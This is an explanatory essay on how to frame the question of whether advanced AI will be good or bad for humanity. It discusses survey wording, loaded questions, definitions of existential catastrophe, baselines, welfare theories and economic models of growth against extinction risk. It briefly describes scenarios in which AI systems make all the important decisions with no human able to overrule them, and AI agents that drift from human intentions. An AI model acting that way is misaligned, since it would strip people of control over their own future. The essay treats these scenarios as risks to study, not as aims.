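# Will AI Be Good or Bad for Humanity? How to Ask Without Assuming the Answer

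## What is being asked when people ask whether AI will be good or bad for humanity?

People who ask whether artificial intelligence (AI) will be good or bad for humanity are asking about the long-term effects of a technology still under development. Most of them mean advanced AI, which is AI that can do most or all of the work people do at least as well as they can. AI researchers, philosophers and pollsters have worded the question differently, and the wording affects which answers a person can give.

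AI Impacts, a research group that surveys people who publish machine learning research, asks one of the more careful versions of this question. Its *How bad a future do ML researchers expect?* (2023) gives the full wording. Respondents assume that "high-level machine intelligence" will exist at some point, then divide 100% of probability among five outcomes for its overall impact on humanity "in the long run". The best outcome is "extremely good", with a rapid increase in human flourishing as the example, and the worst is "extremely bad", with human extinction as the example. The three in between are good on balance, roughly neutral and bad on balance.

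The format is older than that. *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) reports a survey of 170 people, conducted in 2012 and 2013, that used nearly the same five outcomes. Its scale gave an example only at the bad end, "existential catastrophe", which helped respondents imagine the worst outcome but not the best. AI Impacts' version gives an example at each end, but the two are not equivalent, because extinction is a definite event while flourishing can grow by any amount.

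### The parts of the question

Any version of the question requires someone to specify six things: which AI, whose good, what counts as good, what the outcome is compared with, what period it covers, and how certain the answer is. If the questioner leaves one of these open, each respondent makes their own unstated assumption about it.

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024), AI Impacts' report on a 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers, defines high-level machine intelligence as arriving when unaided machines can do every task "better and more cheaply than human workers". Respondents were asked to think of "feasibility, not adoption". Müller and Bostrom, who coined the term for their own earlier survey, required only that a machine be able to do most human professions as well as a typical human does them. They wanted a new term because "artificial general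 intelligence" and "singularity" would have tied the questionnaire to particular groups and opinions. One expert still replied that they could not say what a typical human is, and Müller and Bostrom later conceded that "most" could mean most professions or the professions most people work in. Neither definition specifies who owns the machines or what anyone uses them for, and respondents' guesses about those things may well affect their answers more than the machines' capability does.

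"Humanity" could mean the people alive now, everyone who will ever live, or the species as something that continues over time. "Good" is clarified only by the example of flourishing, which one respondent might take to mean health and plenty and another might take to mean people running their own affairs. Both could imagine the same rich, machine-run future and rate it at opposite ends of the scale.

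The question also doesn't specify a baseline against which to compare a world with AI. Someone might expect life in 2100 to be better than it is today, but worse than it would have been if nobody had built advanced AI. They could call AI's impact positive compared with today or negative compared with a world without advanced AI.

"In the long run" doesn't specify a number of years either. In a separate question on extinction, Grace and colleagues gave some respondents a limit of 100 years. Writers on existential risk often consider much longer periods, up to the roughly one billion years that Earth may remain habitable.

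AI Impacts' question best captures how certain respondents are. They can, for example, put 40% on "extremely good" and 10% on "extremely bad", a view that neither "good" nor "bad" alone would convey. They cannot report benefits and harms separately, because the word "overall" requires them to work out the net effect within each outcome, by whatever method they like.

Two people can therefore give different answers even if their forecasts are identical, or the same answer even if their forecasts are quite different. Any short question probably has this problem. A question that spelled out all six parts would take up a page, and few busy researchers would finish reading it.

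### What a question takes for granted

People can ask a question badly by leaving part of it open, or by filling that part in without saying so. A presupposition of a question is something that anyone who answers it directly has to accept. A university logic handout, *Presuppositions of Questions and Commands*, suggests finding presuppositions by listing the direct answers and looking for what they all presuppose. Every direct answer to "Why did Rex start the fire?" has the form "Rex started the fire because..." or "Rex started the fire in order to...", so the question presupposes that Rex started it.

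By this test, the question "How will AI destroy us?" assumes that AI will destroy us. One person might answer "with an engineered virus" and another "by taking control of the weapons". They disagree about the method, but both accept the outcome before anyone has argued for it.

"How will AI benefit humanity?" has the same form as "How will AI destroy us?" but leans toward a good outcome. Taken literally, it presupposes only that AI will do some good, so a person convinced that AI will be a disaster overall could accept the premise and talk about medicine. But listeners may mistake a list of benefits for a verdict on the whole. Someone who accepts the premise of "How will AI destroy us?" can't also think AI will be good for us overall, because nothing good for us can outlast our destruction.

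A respondent can reject a question's premise. Logicians call a question loaded when it presupposes something the respondent has not agreed to. Lander University's *Complex Question*, another teaching page, discusses the example "Who have you quarreled with today?" Somebody who has quarrelled with no one can say so. On this view, the fallacy lies in what people infer from the answer, not in the question itself. That seems right for conversation, where "it won't destroy us" is a good reply to "How will AI destroy us?" In a questionnaire with fixed options, however, respondents can reject the premise only if the designer included that option.

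"Is AI an existential threat?" passes the test that the other two fail, because a speaker can answer "no" directly without committing to any claim about catastrophe. But the question is still lopsided, because it covers only harm. Somebody who answers "no" may expect AI to end most disease, make everyone slightly poorer, or change very little. Somebody who answers "yes" may still expect AI to do far more good than harm, since a threat is only a possibility. Many researchers hold both views. In the 2023 survey, 48% of those who thought good outcomes were more likely than bad ones gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 5% chance.

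*Are AI existential risks real—and what should we do about them?* (2025), a commentary from the Brookings Institution, a think tank in Washington, has a title that begins with an open question and then presupposes that the answer is "yes". The commentary itself is fairly sceptical, and urges policymakers to address more pressing AI harms first. But in keeping with its title, it focuses on risks. It gives only a few sentences to the possibility that very capable AI would help people flourish, a "benign perspective" that it sets aside before discussing what could go wrong.

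AI Impacts' question has a presupposition too, that high-level machine intelligence will exist, but AI Impacts states it and asks respondents to assume it for the sake of the question. A respondent who thinks such machines will never exist can answer without conceding that they will.

### Extinction and existential catastrophe

The usual definition of existential risk comes from *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013) by Nick Bostrom, a philosopher then at Oxford. On this definition, a risk is existential if it threatens to prematurely end intelligent life that began on Earth, or to permanently and drastically destroy that life's "potential for desirable future development". If the threat comes true, the result is an existential catastrophe. *The Precipice* (Ord, 2020) defines existential risks more briefly as those that threaten "the destruction of humanity's longterm potential".

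Extinction is only one way for that to happen. Ord, also an Oxford philosopher, adds a collapse of civilisation from which there is no recovery, and a dystopia with no way out. Bostrom sorts the possibilities into four classes by means of a benchmark, "technological maturity", which is close to the greatest economic productivity and control over nature that anyone could feasibly achieve:

- human extinction, before humanity reaches technological maturity;
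- permanent stagnation, in which humanity survives but never reaches it;
- flawed realisation, in which humanity reaches it in a way that is dismal and beyond repair;
- subsequent ruination, in which humanity reaches it with good prospects and later loses them for ever.

Bostrom uses "humanity" in an unusual sense, to mean Earth-originating intelligent life rather than the biological species, so the gradual replacement of *Homo sapiens* by descendants of a different kind need not be a catastrophe. Ord agrees that the term should include any new moral agents that humans give rise to, and says he does not think only humans count. The definition matters for AI because a person who reads "human extinction" in a survey and thinks of the species is considering a different event from a person who follows Bostrom and asks whether anything worthwhile has taken its place.

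Both definitions depend mainly on the word "potential", which already contains a judgement of value. Humanity also has the potential for endless war and mass torture, and nobody mourns the loss of those possibilities. The intended meaning covers only good futures, which requires a view about which futures are good. Bostrom makes this judgement explicit with the word "desirable", and he grants that what people should regard as risky at all "depends on an evaluation". Ord makes it explicit when he explains that losing our potential means getting locked into "a bad set of futures".

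Bostrom counts "plateauing" as a form of permanent stagnation, in which progress levels off somewhere above today's level but far below technological maturity, and stays there. If the people in such a world were healthy, peaceful and content for a million years, they would still be living through an existential catastrophe by Bostrom's definition, because so much more was possible. Plenty of readers would call that world a success, and they could do so while agreeing with Bostrom about all the facts.

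In *Concepts of existential catastrophe* (2023), Hilary Greaves, another Oxford philosopher, tests whether a more exact account of "potential" could remove the judgement. She first tries defining humanity's potential as the value of the best future that remains possible. She then imagines a worldwide totalitarian regime that is almost certain to last until humans die out, but has a 1% chance of being overthrown. The best future is still possible, so by this definition humanity has lost almost nothing. That can't be right, because good futures have become much less likely. Greaves therefore prefers to define an existential catastrophe as a large loss of expected value, which is the average value of the possible outcomes, weighted by probability. This definition handles the totalitarian case, but it includes "value" explicitly.

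Premature extinction is the only definition she considers that uses no evaluative terms. Even so, it leaves open how bad extinction would be. A philosopher who adds up the welfare of everyone who ever lives will tend to think early extinction is enormously bad, because it prevents so many lives. Philosophers who give strong priority to reducing suffering, or great weight to what humans do to other animals, may disagree. Bostrom notes that his definition doesn't require an existential catastrophe to be bad all things considered, though he thinks it usually would be.

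AI Impacts gave "human extinction" as its example in place of Müller and Bostrom's "existential catastrophe", which left respondents with one fewer value judgement to make. They still had to judge what counts as "extremely bad", which, as AI Impacts points out, is not limited to extinction. To find out what people had in mind, the survey team added questions about "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species", a phrase that covers two quite different events. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues (2025) keep the phrase in the published version of the study.

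Disempowerment is humans' loss of the ability to shape what happens to them and to the world. It could happen while everyone is alive and even comfortable, if AI systems made all the decisions that matter and no one could overrule them.

Value loss means the future turns out far less good than it could have been, whoever controls it. MacAskill (2025) argues in *Better Futures* that avoiding catastrophes like extinction is not enough, because humanity could survive and still fall far short of what is possible.

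There are also more terms for bad outcomes than for good ones. Greaves discusses a counterpart that Ord and Owen Cotton-Barratt proposed, the "existential eucatastrophe", which is an event that raises the expected value of the future by as much as an existential catastrophe would lower it. She gives "friendly" advanced AI as a possible example. The question "Is AI an existential eucatastrophe?" would be as one-sided as the familiar one about threats, and hardly anyone would understand it.

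### When the facts stay the same

A question can push people towards an answer even when it has no false premise and no missing half. A framing effect is a change in people's answers caused by how a question or description is presented, with the facts unchanged. *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice* (Tversky and Kahneman, 1981) contains the classic demonstration. The two psychologists gave short questionnaires to students at Stanford University and the University of British Columbia. In one problem, students chose between two programmes to fight a disease outbreak that would otherwise kill 600 people.

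One group of 152 read about two programmes described in terms of lives saved. The first would save 200 people for certain, while the second had a one-in-three chance of saving all 600 and a two-in-three chance of saving nobody. A different group of 155 read descriptions in terms of deaths. Under the first programme 400 people would die, while under the second there was a one-in-three chance that nobody would die and a two-in-three chance that all 600 would.

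| Wording | Chose the certain outcome | Chose the gamble |
|---|---|---|
| Lives saved | 72% | 28% |
| Lives lost | 22% | 78% |

The programmes are the same in both versions, because if 200 of 600 people live, 400 die. The gamble also has the same expected value as the certain outcome, since a third of 600 is 200. Yet support for the certain outcome fell by 50 percentage points when the wording changed from survivors to deaths. Tversky and Kahneman found the same reversal in several other groups, including university faculty and physicians, so ignorance of arithmetic is unlikely to explain it.

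Their explanation is that people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point, and that each further gain or loss counts for less than the one before. Readers who see the word "saved" tend to start from 600 deaths. Saving 200 people then feels more than a third as good as saving 600, so the sure option looks attractive. When the word is "die", they tend to start from no deaths, and 400 deaths feel more than two-thirds as bad as 600, so they gamble to avoid them.

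The baseline in the question about AI plays much the same role as the reference point in this experiment. A writer who starts from a world where people go on dying of diseases that AI might cure presents advanced AI as a chance to save lives, while one who starts from today's world, with everyone in it alive, presents it as a gamble with those lives. But Tversky and Kahneman could show that their two versions were equivalent because they had stipulated every number. Nobody can do that for AI, so when two wordings of the AI question draw different answers, respondents may have reacted to the phrasing or noticed that the questions ask about different things.

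## Good or bad for whom, compared with what, and over what period?

The verdict on AI can reverse when people change whose lives they count, what they compare the outcome with, or when they stop counting. This is easiest to see in invented cases with fixed numbers, where people can't disagree about the forecast.

### Whose gains and losses count

In a hypothetical society of 100 people, AI makes the owners of AI companies very rich, cures people with a serious illness, and leaves everyone else with somewhat less income and standing. Each person has a score for how well their life goes.

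| Group | People | Score without AI | Score with AI | Change for the whole group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Owners of AI companies | 5 | 80 | 200 | +600 |
| People whose illness AI cures | 15 | 20 | 50 | +450 |
| Everyone else | 80 | 60 | 55 | −400 |
| All | 100 | 55 on average | 61.5 on average | +650 |

The average score rises, but 80 of the 100 people end up worse off. Someone who judges by the average will call AI good for this society, while someone who counts winners and losers will call it bad. Someone who cares most about the worst off will also call it good, because the lowest score has risen from 20 to 50. Without the cure, the average would still rise, to 57, but only the five owners would gain.

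*The Economics of p(doom)* (2025), a paper on AI and existential risk, considers what a very powerful AI would do if it pursued one of these standards on humanity's behalf. An AI that maximised average welfare would ignore how that welfare was distributed. One that followed the philosopher John Rawls and prioritised the worst off would redistribute until everyone consumed the same amount. The paper concludes that bad outcomes for many people remain plausible even when the AI's goals agree with human goals in principle.

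Total and average welfare always rise or fall together if the population stays the same size, but one can rise while the other falls if the size changes. If AI also led to 100 extra people with scores of 20 each, the total would be 8,150, compared with 5,500 without AI, but the average would be 40.75, compared with 55.

Whether those extra people count in AI's favour depends on a long-running dispute in ethics. On a person-affecting view, the value of an outcome depends on how it affects particular individuals. The philosopher Derek Parfit put the idea as "what is bad must be bad for someone", which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Nonidentity Problem* takes as its starting point. On an impersonal view, what matters is how much welfare there is, whoever has it.

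The person-affecting view seems less like common sense when applied to the distant future. Small changes in when people conceive lead to different children, so any large change in how people live soon leads to a different population. Parfit asked how many of us could claim that we would have existed without the invention of railways and cars. Advanced AI would presumably affect who is born at least as much. If AI produced a shabby world, a person living in it in 2150 whose life was worth living could not say that AI had made them worse off, because without AI they would never have existed.

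Many philosophers find that conclusion absurd and judge outcomes by total welfare instead. They then face what Parfit called the repugnant conclusion, that a vast population with lives barely worth living could be better than a smaller one that flourishes. Others keep the person-affecting idea and argue that a choice can harm someone without leaving them worse off than they would otherwise have been. No proposal has won general agreement.

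Bostrom has written both from the perspective of maximising total welfare and from that of people now alive. *Astronomical Waste* (Bostrom, 2003) estimates how many lives the stars in our part of the universe could support, and concludes that anyone who wants to maximise total welfare should accept almost any delay in technology for the sake of safety. Reducing existential risk by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than 10 million years, because galaxies last for billions of years and 10 million years is only 1% of one billion. But everyone now alive would die during such a delay, so a utilitarian who cares about particular people has to weigh the risk of a catastrophe against the certainty of people dying of old age while they wait.

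More than twenty years later, Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026) analyzed that balance for people alive today. Under most of the assumptions he tried, the best delay before developing superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human) was at most a few years. The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström objects in *Full speed ahead!* that the analysis leaves out future generations, whom he and many others care about. Bostrom acknowledged this limit in a discussion of the paper on the forum LessWrong. He wrote that he would not argue that the person-affecting stance, which here means considering only people alive today, is the correct one, only that it may form part of a more plausible view.

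People alive today also have different interests. Bostrom points out that the old, the sick and the poor have less to lose from an early launch and less time to wait for a safer one, while the young and comfortable can more easily wait. If a government gives extra weight to the worst off, as many economists recommend, the case for launching early gets stronger. In the society of 100, the 15 sick people might reasonably want AI this year even if 80 others would rather never have it.

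The count could also extend beyond humans. An AI-driven boom in drug research might use up many more laboratory mice, or replace them with simulations, and a tally of human welfare would miss the difference. AI systems themselves may come to have interests. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026), a theoretical paper on how AI agents could change an economy, reduces this issue to a single number, λ, between 0 and 1. At each moment, social welfare is

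U(human consumption) + λ · V(resources consumed by AI agents that have drifted from human intentions).

If λ is 0, every resource those agents consume is wasted. If λ is 1, their consumption counts as the welfare of humanity's successors, and even a collapse in human consumption could be acceptable if the successors did well enough. The economics doesn't determine λ, and whether such successors could make a future good is a separate question.

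If AI systems do have welfare, it may be hard to measure on the same scale as ours. Caviola and Saad (2025), in *Futures with Digital Minds*, asked experts to estimate how much of all digital welfare, ten years after the first digital mind, would belong to minds with over 1,000 times a human's capacity for welfare. The median answer was 7.5% and the most common was 0%, but the mean was 23.1%, so a minority must have given much higher figures. Some respondents doubted that a capacity 1,000 times greater than a human's makes sense.

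### Compared with what

The standard rule among government economists is to compare a proposal with what would happen without it. HM Treasury's *The Green Book* (2026), the British finance ministry's manual for appraising public spending, applies this rule to government projects. A version quoted in the magazine Prospect asks for the net value to society "compared to continuing with business as usual". In the United States, the GW Regulatory Studies Center (2023) compared old and proposed federal guidance on regulation and found that both encourage agencies to use a "no-action" baseline and to forecast how markets and other conditions would change by themselves. By this rule, today's world is the wrong baseline because it will change even without the proposal.

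The rule works less well for AI. If a government takes "no action", companies carry on building AI, so business as usual already includes it. Anyone who wants to judge AI has to compare it with some other course of events, and there are several candidates. Suppose the world of 2060 would score 60 if AI were built roughly as companies are building it now.

| Compared with | Score | Verdict on AI |
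|---|---|---|
| Today's world | 50 | Good, by 10 |
| 2060 without advanced AI | 65 | Bad, by 5 |
| 2060 with AI that arrived more slowly | 70 | Bad, by 10 |
| 2060 with AI that a less careful rival built first | 40 | Good, by 20 |

The scores are arbitrary, and somebody else might put the world without advanced AI at 30. Such a world would have its own diseases, wars and dangerous technologies. Bostrom stresses that about 170,000 people die every day, and he compares developing AI to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition, rejecting the popular comparison with Russian roulette. The two analogies assume different baselines, since a healthy person can refuse to play roulette and stay healthy, while a patient who refuses the surgery will die anyway. The surgery analogy suits individuals better than humanity as a whole, because every individual will die but humanity can continue.

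The baseline can also improve without advanced AI. In one of Bostrom's examples, people become confident that ageing will slow by 90% within five years. They might then sensibly delay superintelligence for 50 years, because five years at today's death rate plus 45 years at a tenth of it is equivalent to waiting 9.5 years at today's rate. So a forecast about ordinary medicine can by itself change the verdict on AI.

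The comparison with a rival needs the most care, because every developer can make it. Two companies could each score their own AI at 60 and the other's at 40, and each conclude that building its own quickly does good, even if both agree that slower development would score 70. Their reasoning supports "better us than them", which is much weaker than "AI will be good".

### The whole effect and the next step

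Judging AI as a whole means comparing a world that has it with a world that never does. Almost nobody can choose between those worlds. A company decides whether to release one more model, and a legislature decides whether to allow one more data centre. The effect of that one additional model or data centre, which economists call the marginal effect, can be bad even if the effect of AI as a whole is good, and vice versa.

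Bostrom first compares launching superintelligence now with never launching it, then considers how long to wait. Suppose, in a simplified version of his model, that an immediate launch has a 20% chance of killing everyone, and that success would bring enormously long and healthy lives. People alive today then have an 80% chance of reaching the good outcome. Bostrom assumes that about 2.5% of them die during each year of waiting. If a year of safety research cuts the risk to 15%, their chance becomes 0.975 × 0.85, or about 83%, and waiting helps. If research cuts the risk only to 19%, their chance is 0.975 × 0.81, or about 79%, and waiting hurts. An immediate launch is better for them than no launch in both cases, so only the answer to "Should it come sooner?" changes, not the answer to "Is AI good?"

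The timing of a step matters too. Bostrom expects safety research to go fastest just after developers have a working system to study, so his models often favour moving quickly until that point and pausing briefly before full deployment. Speeding up by a month could therefore be good early on and bad later, for the same people under the same assumptions. Those results depend on his guesses about how fast safety research will progress, which nobody can yet measure, but the distinction between speeding up early and speeding up late doesn't depend on those guesses.

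### Questions that put the choice back

People decide what AI to build, when to release it and who receives the proceeds. The question "Will AI be good for humanity?" makes it easy to overlook these decisions because, like "Will it rain tomorrow?", it invites a forecast of something that will happen to us. Rudolf and Florence, two bloggers, give an extreme example in their Effective Altruism Forum essay on AI's potential benefits. They quote the figurehead of effective accelerationism, a movement in favour of the fastest possible technological progress, as arguing that "You cannot stop the acceleration" and might as well embrace it.

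No single person or company can stop AI development, but its course depends on many decisions that could go either way. A conditional question makes such a decision explicit: "If governments let developers release advanced AI only after independent safety tests, will it be better for people now alive than if they don't?" This specifies a choice, a baseline and a group of people, and someone can answer it without being an optimist or a pessimist about AI in general.

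Job losses show how much the condition can matter. Jess Whittlestone notes in *Maybe job displacement is an extreme risk* that people usually discuss job losses as a harm to the individuals who lose work. A universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone, is a natural remedy for that harm. Whittlestone worries more that humans in general could lose their influence over an economy that no longer needs their labour, which a payment does little to address. She suggests asking whether people should keep certain jobs in politics, the economy and infrastructure to preserve humanity's power as a whole. The same respondent could easily give different answers under the conditions "if AI replaces most workers and everyone gets an income" and "if AI replaces most workers but people keep the posts that carry power".

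The condition has to be specific. "If there is a pause in AI development" might mean that a leading company uses up its head start on extra safety work, that one government imposes a moratorium, or that most countries sign a ban. Bostrom expects these to go wrong in different ways. For example, a national moratorium that exempts the armed forces could push AI research into secret military projects, while a tightly enforced global ban could become permanent. A question about a pause that works as its supporters intend will also get a more favorable answer than one about an attempt to achieve a pause.

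Conditional questions can also lead respondents to imagine more than the stated condition. For example, governments may be most likely to adopt strict rules after a serious accident. A respondent asked to imagine strict rules may therefore also imagine that AI has turned out to be dangerous, and rate that world badly for that reason. The question should tell respondents to assume that only the rules are different.

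A policy can also respond to what people learn. In Bostrom's most elaborate model, developers test a system repeatedly and keep working on it until the results look good enough to launch. The model assumes crude tests that can distinguish a terrible system from one that is not obviously terrible, but usually can't distinguish a 10% risk from a 20% one. Even so, the tests improve the expected outcome, assuming the people in charge act on the results.

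Häggström thinks nobody should build superintelligence without the informed consent of at least a solid majority of the world's population, and he criticises Bostrom for never mentioning consent. Someone could accept all of Bostrom's figures and still agree with Häggström, because a gamble might be good for people on average without anyone having the right to take it for them.

### How long to keep counting

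Suppose that AI throws many people out of work and unsettles politics for 20 years, then gives everyone cheap energy and long, healthy lives for the next 200. If each bad year counts as −3 and each good year as +1, compared with a world without AI, the running total is −60 after 20 years, returns to zero in year 80, and reaches +140 by year 220. Respondents will call this future bad if they take "the long run" to mean 50 years and good if they take it to mean 200.

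History offers some support for the pattern. *How AI could create the world's biggest problems*, by the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours, compares advanced AI with the agricultural and industrial revolutions. Crowded settlements exposed people to epidemics and organised warfare, and factories brought pollution, but these changes also led to cities, writing, and goods that only the rich could once afford. Rudolf and Florence call the Industrial Revolution "arguably the best and most important thing that ever happened". The people who benefit from it today did not work in the first mills, so judging it over a longer period also changes whose welfare counts.

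If the order is reversed, with 20 good years at +3 followed by 200 bad ones at −1, the total is +60 after 20 years and −140 at the end. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* describes how this might happen. Companies replace junior staff with cheaper AI agents, and output rises. But juniors become experts by doing routine work, so after some years fewer people can tell whether the agents' work is any good. Software that passes every test may contain a serious flaw that nobody is left to notice. Measured output can keep growing while such flaws build up, until something unusual happens and many systems fail together. The paper is a theoretical model and doesn't estimate how likely this is. It also describes how people could avoid this by keeping their skills through realistic simulated practice, perhaps with AI's help.

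Parfit imagined a community that uses up its natural resources, which makes life slightly better for two centuries and much worse afterwards. The choice also changes who is born later, so on a strict person-affecting view it harms nobody. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Parfit concluded that this view is missing something, since such a large fall in the quality of life must surely count against the choice.

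Even people who agree on the period may disagree about how much each year matters. HM Treasury's *Green Book supplementary guidance: discounting* recommends giving costs and benefits less weight the later they arrive. At a rate of 3% a year, which Bostrom treats as medium, the 20 bad years in the first case come to about −45 and the 200 good years to only about +18. The total changes from +140 to −27, and in the reversed case from −140 to +27. Officials routinely use discounting to compare roads and hospitals, but utilitarian philosophers commonly reject it for welfare itself, as Bostrom notes, because a person's pain is just as severe if it happens in a later century.

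The order of events may also matter. Some philosophers think a life that starts badly and improves is better than one that starts well and declines, even when both contain the same total welfare. It isn't obvious that this applies to the history of a species, which nobody lives through from beginning to end.

### What makes a life go well

Every score so far assumes that people agree on what makes a life good. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being* divides the main theories into three groups, which define a good life by pleasure, by satisfied desires, or by a list of things that are good for people whether or not they want them. Each can be applied to Ines, who is healthy, cheerful and well off. AI systems manage her money, choose her projects, smooth over her quarrels and tell her how to vote. She has real friends and a real garden. She has lived this way since childhood,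 doesn't understand how the systems work, and would be helpless without them.

A hedonist, who measures a life by its balance of pleasure over pain, should say that Ines is doing very well. The usual objection comes from Robert Nozick's thought experiment about an experience machine, which would give its users any experiences they liked while they lay unaware of the real world. Many people would refuse to plug in, apparently because they want to do things as well as feel them. This objection applies only partly to Ines, who does much less for herself than she could but has real friends.

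Someone who cares about satisfied desires will also think at first that Ines's life is going well, because she gets nearly everything she wants. The problem is where her wants come from. Parfit imagined a harmless, free drug that gives no pleasure but creates a strong craving every morning. If each satisfied craving made life better, people would have a reason to become addicts, which seems wrong. Ines's daily need for her assistant may be partly like that craving. One response is to give more weight to what people want for their lives as a whole, and Ines is content with hers.

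Another case in the literature is a bigger problem for her. An orphan who has grown up in a monastery chooses to remain a monk, but he has no idea what life outside would be like, so his choice is weak evidence of what would be best for him. Some philosophers therefore look to what people would want if they knew all the relevant facts. If Ines were fully informed, she might choose to run her own affairs. She might also see how much time other people spend on tax returns and decide to keep her life as it is, in which case this theory would count it as a good one.

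Theories with a list are the most likely to imply that something is wrong with Ines's life. If the list includes autonomy and knowledge, she lacks two important goods, however happy she is. It probably also includes friendship and pleasure, which she has, so the overall judgment depends on how much weight each good gets. Critics call such lists elitist because they imply that something can be good for people who neither enjoy it nor want it. One compromise is to count a good on the list only when the person also enjoys or wants it. On that view, forcing independence on an unwilling Ines would not help her.

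Rudolf and Florence are optimistic about lives without work, and point to Victorian aristocrats and successful start-up founders who filled their leisure with art, science and socializing. They also ask who is to say no if people in a rich future want petty dramas and status games. Their examples don't quite match Ines, though, because a Victorian aristocrat depended on servants but could dismiss them.

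The theories also disagree about the AI. *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds* (2026) observes that these theories might lead to conflicting conclusions about the welfare of digital minds even if everyone agreed on what the future contains. Suppose Ines's assistant has something like desires but feels nothing. A philosopher who defines welfare by satisfied desires might conclude that the assistant's life goes well whenever it helps her, while a hedonist would conclude that it has no welfare.

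## Can large benefits and a chance of catastrophe be added into one verdict?

After deciding whose lives to count, what to compare AI with and how far ahead to look, a person still has to combine the chance of large benefits with the chance of catastrophe. They might conclude that a good outcome is more likely than a bad one, that the expected value of AI is positive, or that the gamble is worth taking. These claims sound alike, but the second doesn't follow from the first, nor the third from the second.

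Suppose a respondent divides their probability among AI Impacts' five outcomes and then gives each outcome a value, where zero means a world without advanced AI.

| Outcome | Probability | Value | Probability × value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extremely good | 20% | +100 | +20 |
| On balance good | 35% | +10 | +3.5 |
| More or less neutral | 20% | 0 | 0 |
| On balance bad | 15% | −10 | −1.5 |
| Extremely bad | 10% | −100 | −10 |
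| Expected value | | | +12 |

Good outcomes have a 55% chance and bad ones 25%, so this person can say that AI will probably be good. The expected value is also positive, but that depends on valuing the worst outcome at −100, which makes it as bad as the best outcome is good. If the respondent takes "extremely bad" to mean extinction and values it at −1,000, the expected value drops to −78 with the same probabilities. The other four outcomes contribute +22 and the worst has a 10% chance, so the expected value is negative whenever the worst outcome is valued below −220. Someone who thinks extinction is twice as bad as flourishing is good gets +2, while someone who thinks it is three times as bad gets −8. A survey that collects only probabilities can't distinguish between these two people.

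The expected value can also be positive when the outcome will probably be bad. For example, a 30% chance of +100 and a 70% chance of −10 give an expected value of +23.

Whether the gamble is worth taking also depends on the other options. If waiting ten years has an expected value of +20, launching now at +12 is a mistake. People may also reasonably turn down a gamble with a positive expected value because they dislike risk or think nobody has the right to take it on everyone's behalf.

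### How much risk extra wealth is worth

The values in the table are invented, but economists can put death and money on one scale by looking at how much people will pay to avoid small risks of dying. In *The A.I. Dilemma*, Stanford economist Jones (2023) used this method to ask how much existential risk would be worth accepting in exchange for faster economic growth. Jones suspects that the benefits and the danger go together, since an AI powerful enough to transform living standards is also the kind most likely to threaten humanity.

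In his simpler model, a planner who wants to maximise expected welfare chooses how many years to run an advanced AI. Each year raises everyone's consumption by 10%, compared with about 2% a year in the United States over the past 150 years, but also carries a 1% chance of killing everyone. To keep the mathematics simple, he assumes that all the growth and danger arrive at once and that the survivors' consumption then stays constant for ever.

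One more year is worth it as long as

δ · v(c) ≤ g,

where δ is the yearly risk of extinction, g is the yearly growth in consumption, and v(c) is the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. American estimates put a year of life at around $250,000, and the average American consumes about $40,000 a year, so v is now about 6. With growth of 10% and a risk of 1%, the planner should stop when v reaches 10.

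Life becomes more valuable as people get richer, because they have more to lose by dying and less use for another purchase. How fast this happens depends on γ, which measures how quickly extra consumption loses its worth. If γ is 1, each doubling of consumption adds the same amount of welfare, without limit. Consumption then has to grow 55-fold before v, the value of life, reaches 10, which takes 40 years. The planner accepts a one-in-three chance of ending humanity over that time.

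If γ is 2, welfare has a ceiling. On a scale where death is 0 and an average American life today is 6, the ceiling is 7, so even infinite wealth could raise that American's welfare by only a sixth. v reaches 10 once consumption has risen by just 57%, and the planner stops after four and a half years, having accepted a 4% risk. If γ is 3, the planner stops after about two and a half years and accepts a 2% risk.

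Doubling the yearly risk to 2% changes the answer more than any of this. The stopping point falls to 5, below today's value of 6, so the planner should never switch the AI on, even if γ is 1. Jones describes both risk figures as "completely made up". He chose them to show how the trade-off works, and nobody has evidence that could show whether the risk is 1% or 2%.

The simple model also assumes that the economy doesn't grow without AI. Houlden (2024), in *'The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk'*, added ordinary growth of 2% a year and spread the danger over time. In one case the best length of time to run the AI fell from 37 years to 15, and in another the AI was no longer worth running at all.

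People at different levels of wealth would also choose differently. Under Jones's formula, with γ at 2, a person who consumes half as much as the average American values a year of life at only 2.5 times their yearly consumption, and would run the AI for a while even at a 2% yearly risk. In *At what point do we decide AI's risks outweigh its promise?* (2024), an article from the Stanford Institute for Economic Policy Research, Jones says that the entrepreneurs who design AI may be more willing than the average person to take such gambles if they are unusually tolerant of risk.

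### Why longer lives change the answer

In Jones's second model, the planner chooses once between adopting AI and never using it. Adoption carries a one-time risk of extinction, and Jones uses the model to find the highest risk worth taking. Without AI, consumption grows by 2% a year and 1% of people die each year, which implies a life expectancy of 100 years. With AI, consumption either grows by 10% a year or immediately becomes infinite. AI may also halve the death rate, which would raise life expectancy to 200 years.

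| γ | 10% growth, same lifespan | 10% growth, double lifespan | Infinite consumption, same lifespan | Infinite consumption, double lifespan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35.0% | 57.2% | 93.4% | 95.1% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29.0% | 7.1% | 30.4% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% | 26.9% |

The 7.1% for infinite consumption follows from the ceiling on welfare. If the choice were between today's consumption forever (welfare of 6) and unlimited consumption (welfare of 7), a planner could accept a risk of up to one in seven, about 14%. But ordinary growth would bring people much of the way to the ceiling anyway, which halves the acceptable risk under Jones's assumptions.

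Longer lives raise the limit so much because the ceiling doesn't apply to them. Jones says they are "in the same units" as existential risk, since both affect how long people live. The planner in effect discounts the future by 2% a year: 1% for the death rate and 1% for impatience (net of births). If AI cuts the death rate to 0.5%, the total falls to 1.5%, and the future counts for a third more. That gain alone justifies a risk of up to 25%, even if AI adds nothing to consumption, which is why the limits for γ of 2 and 3 are so close together once lifespans double.

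So two people who agree about the danger and economic growth could still disagree about AI for a medical reason, because only one of them expects it to slow ageing.

### The same gamble for different people

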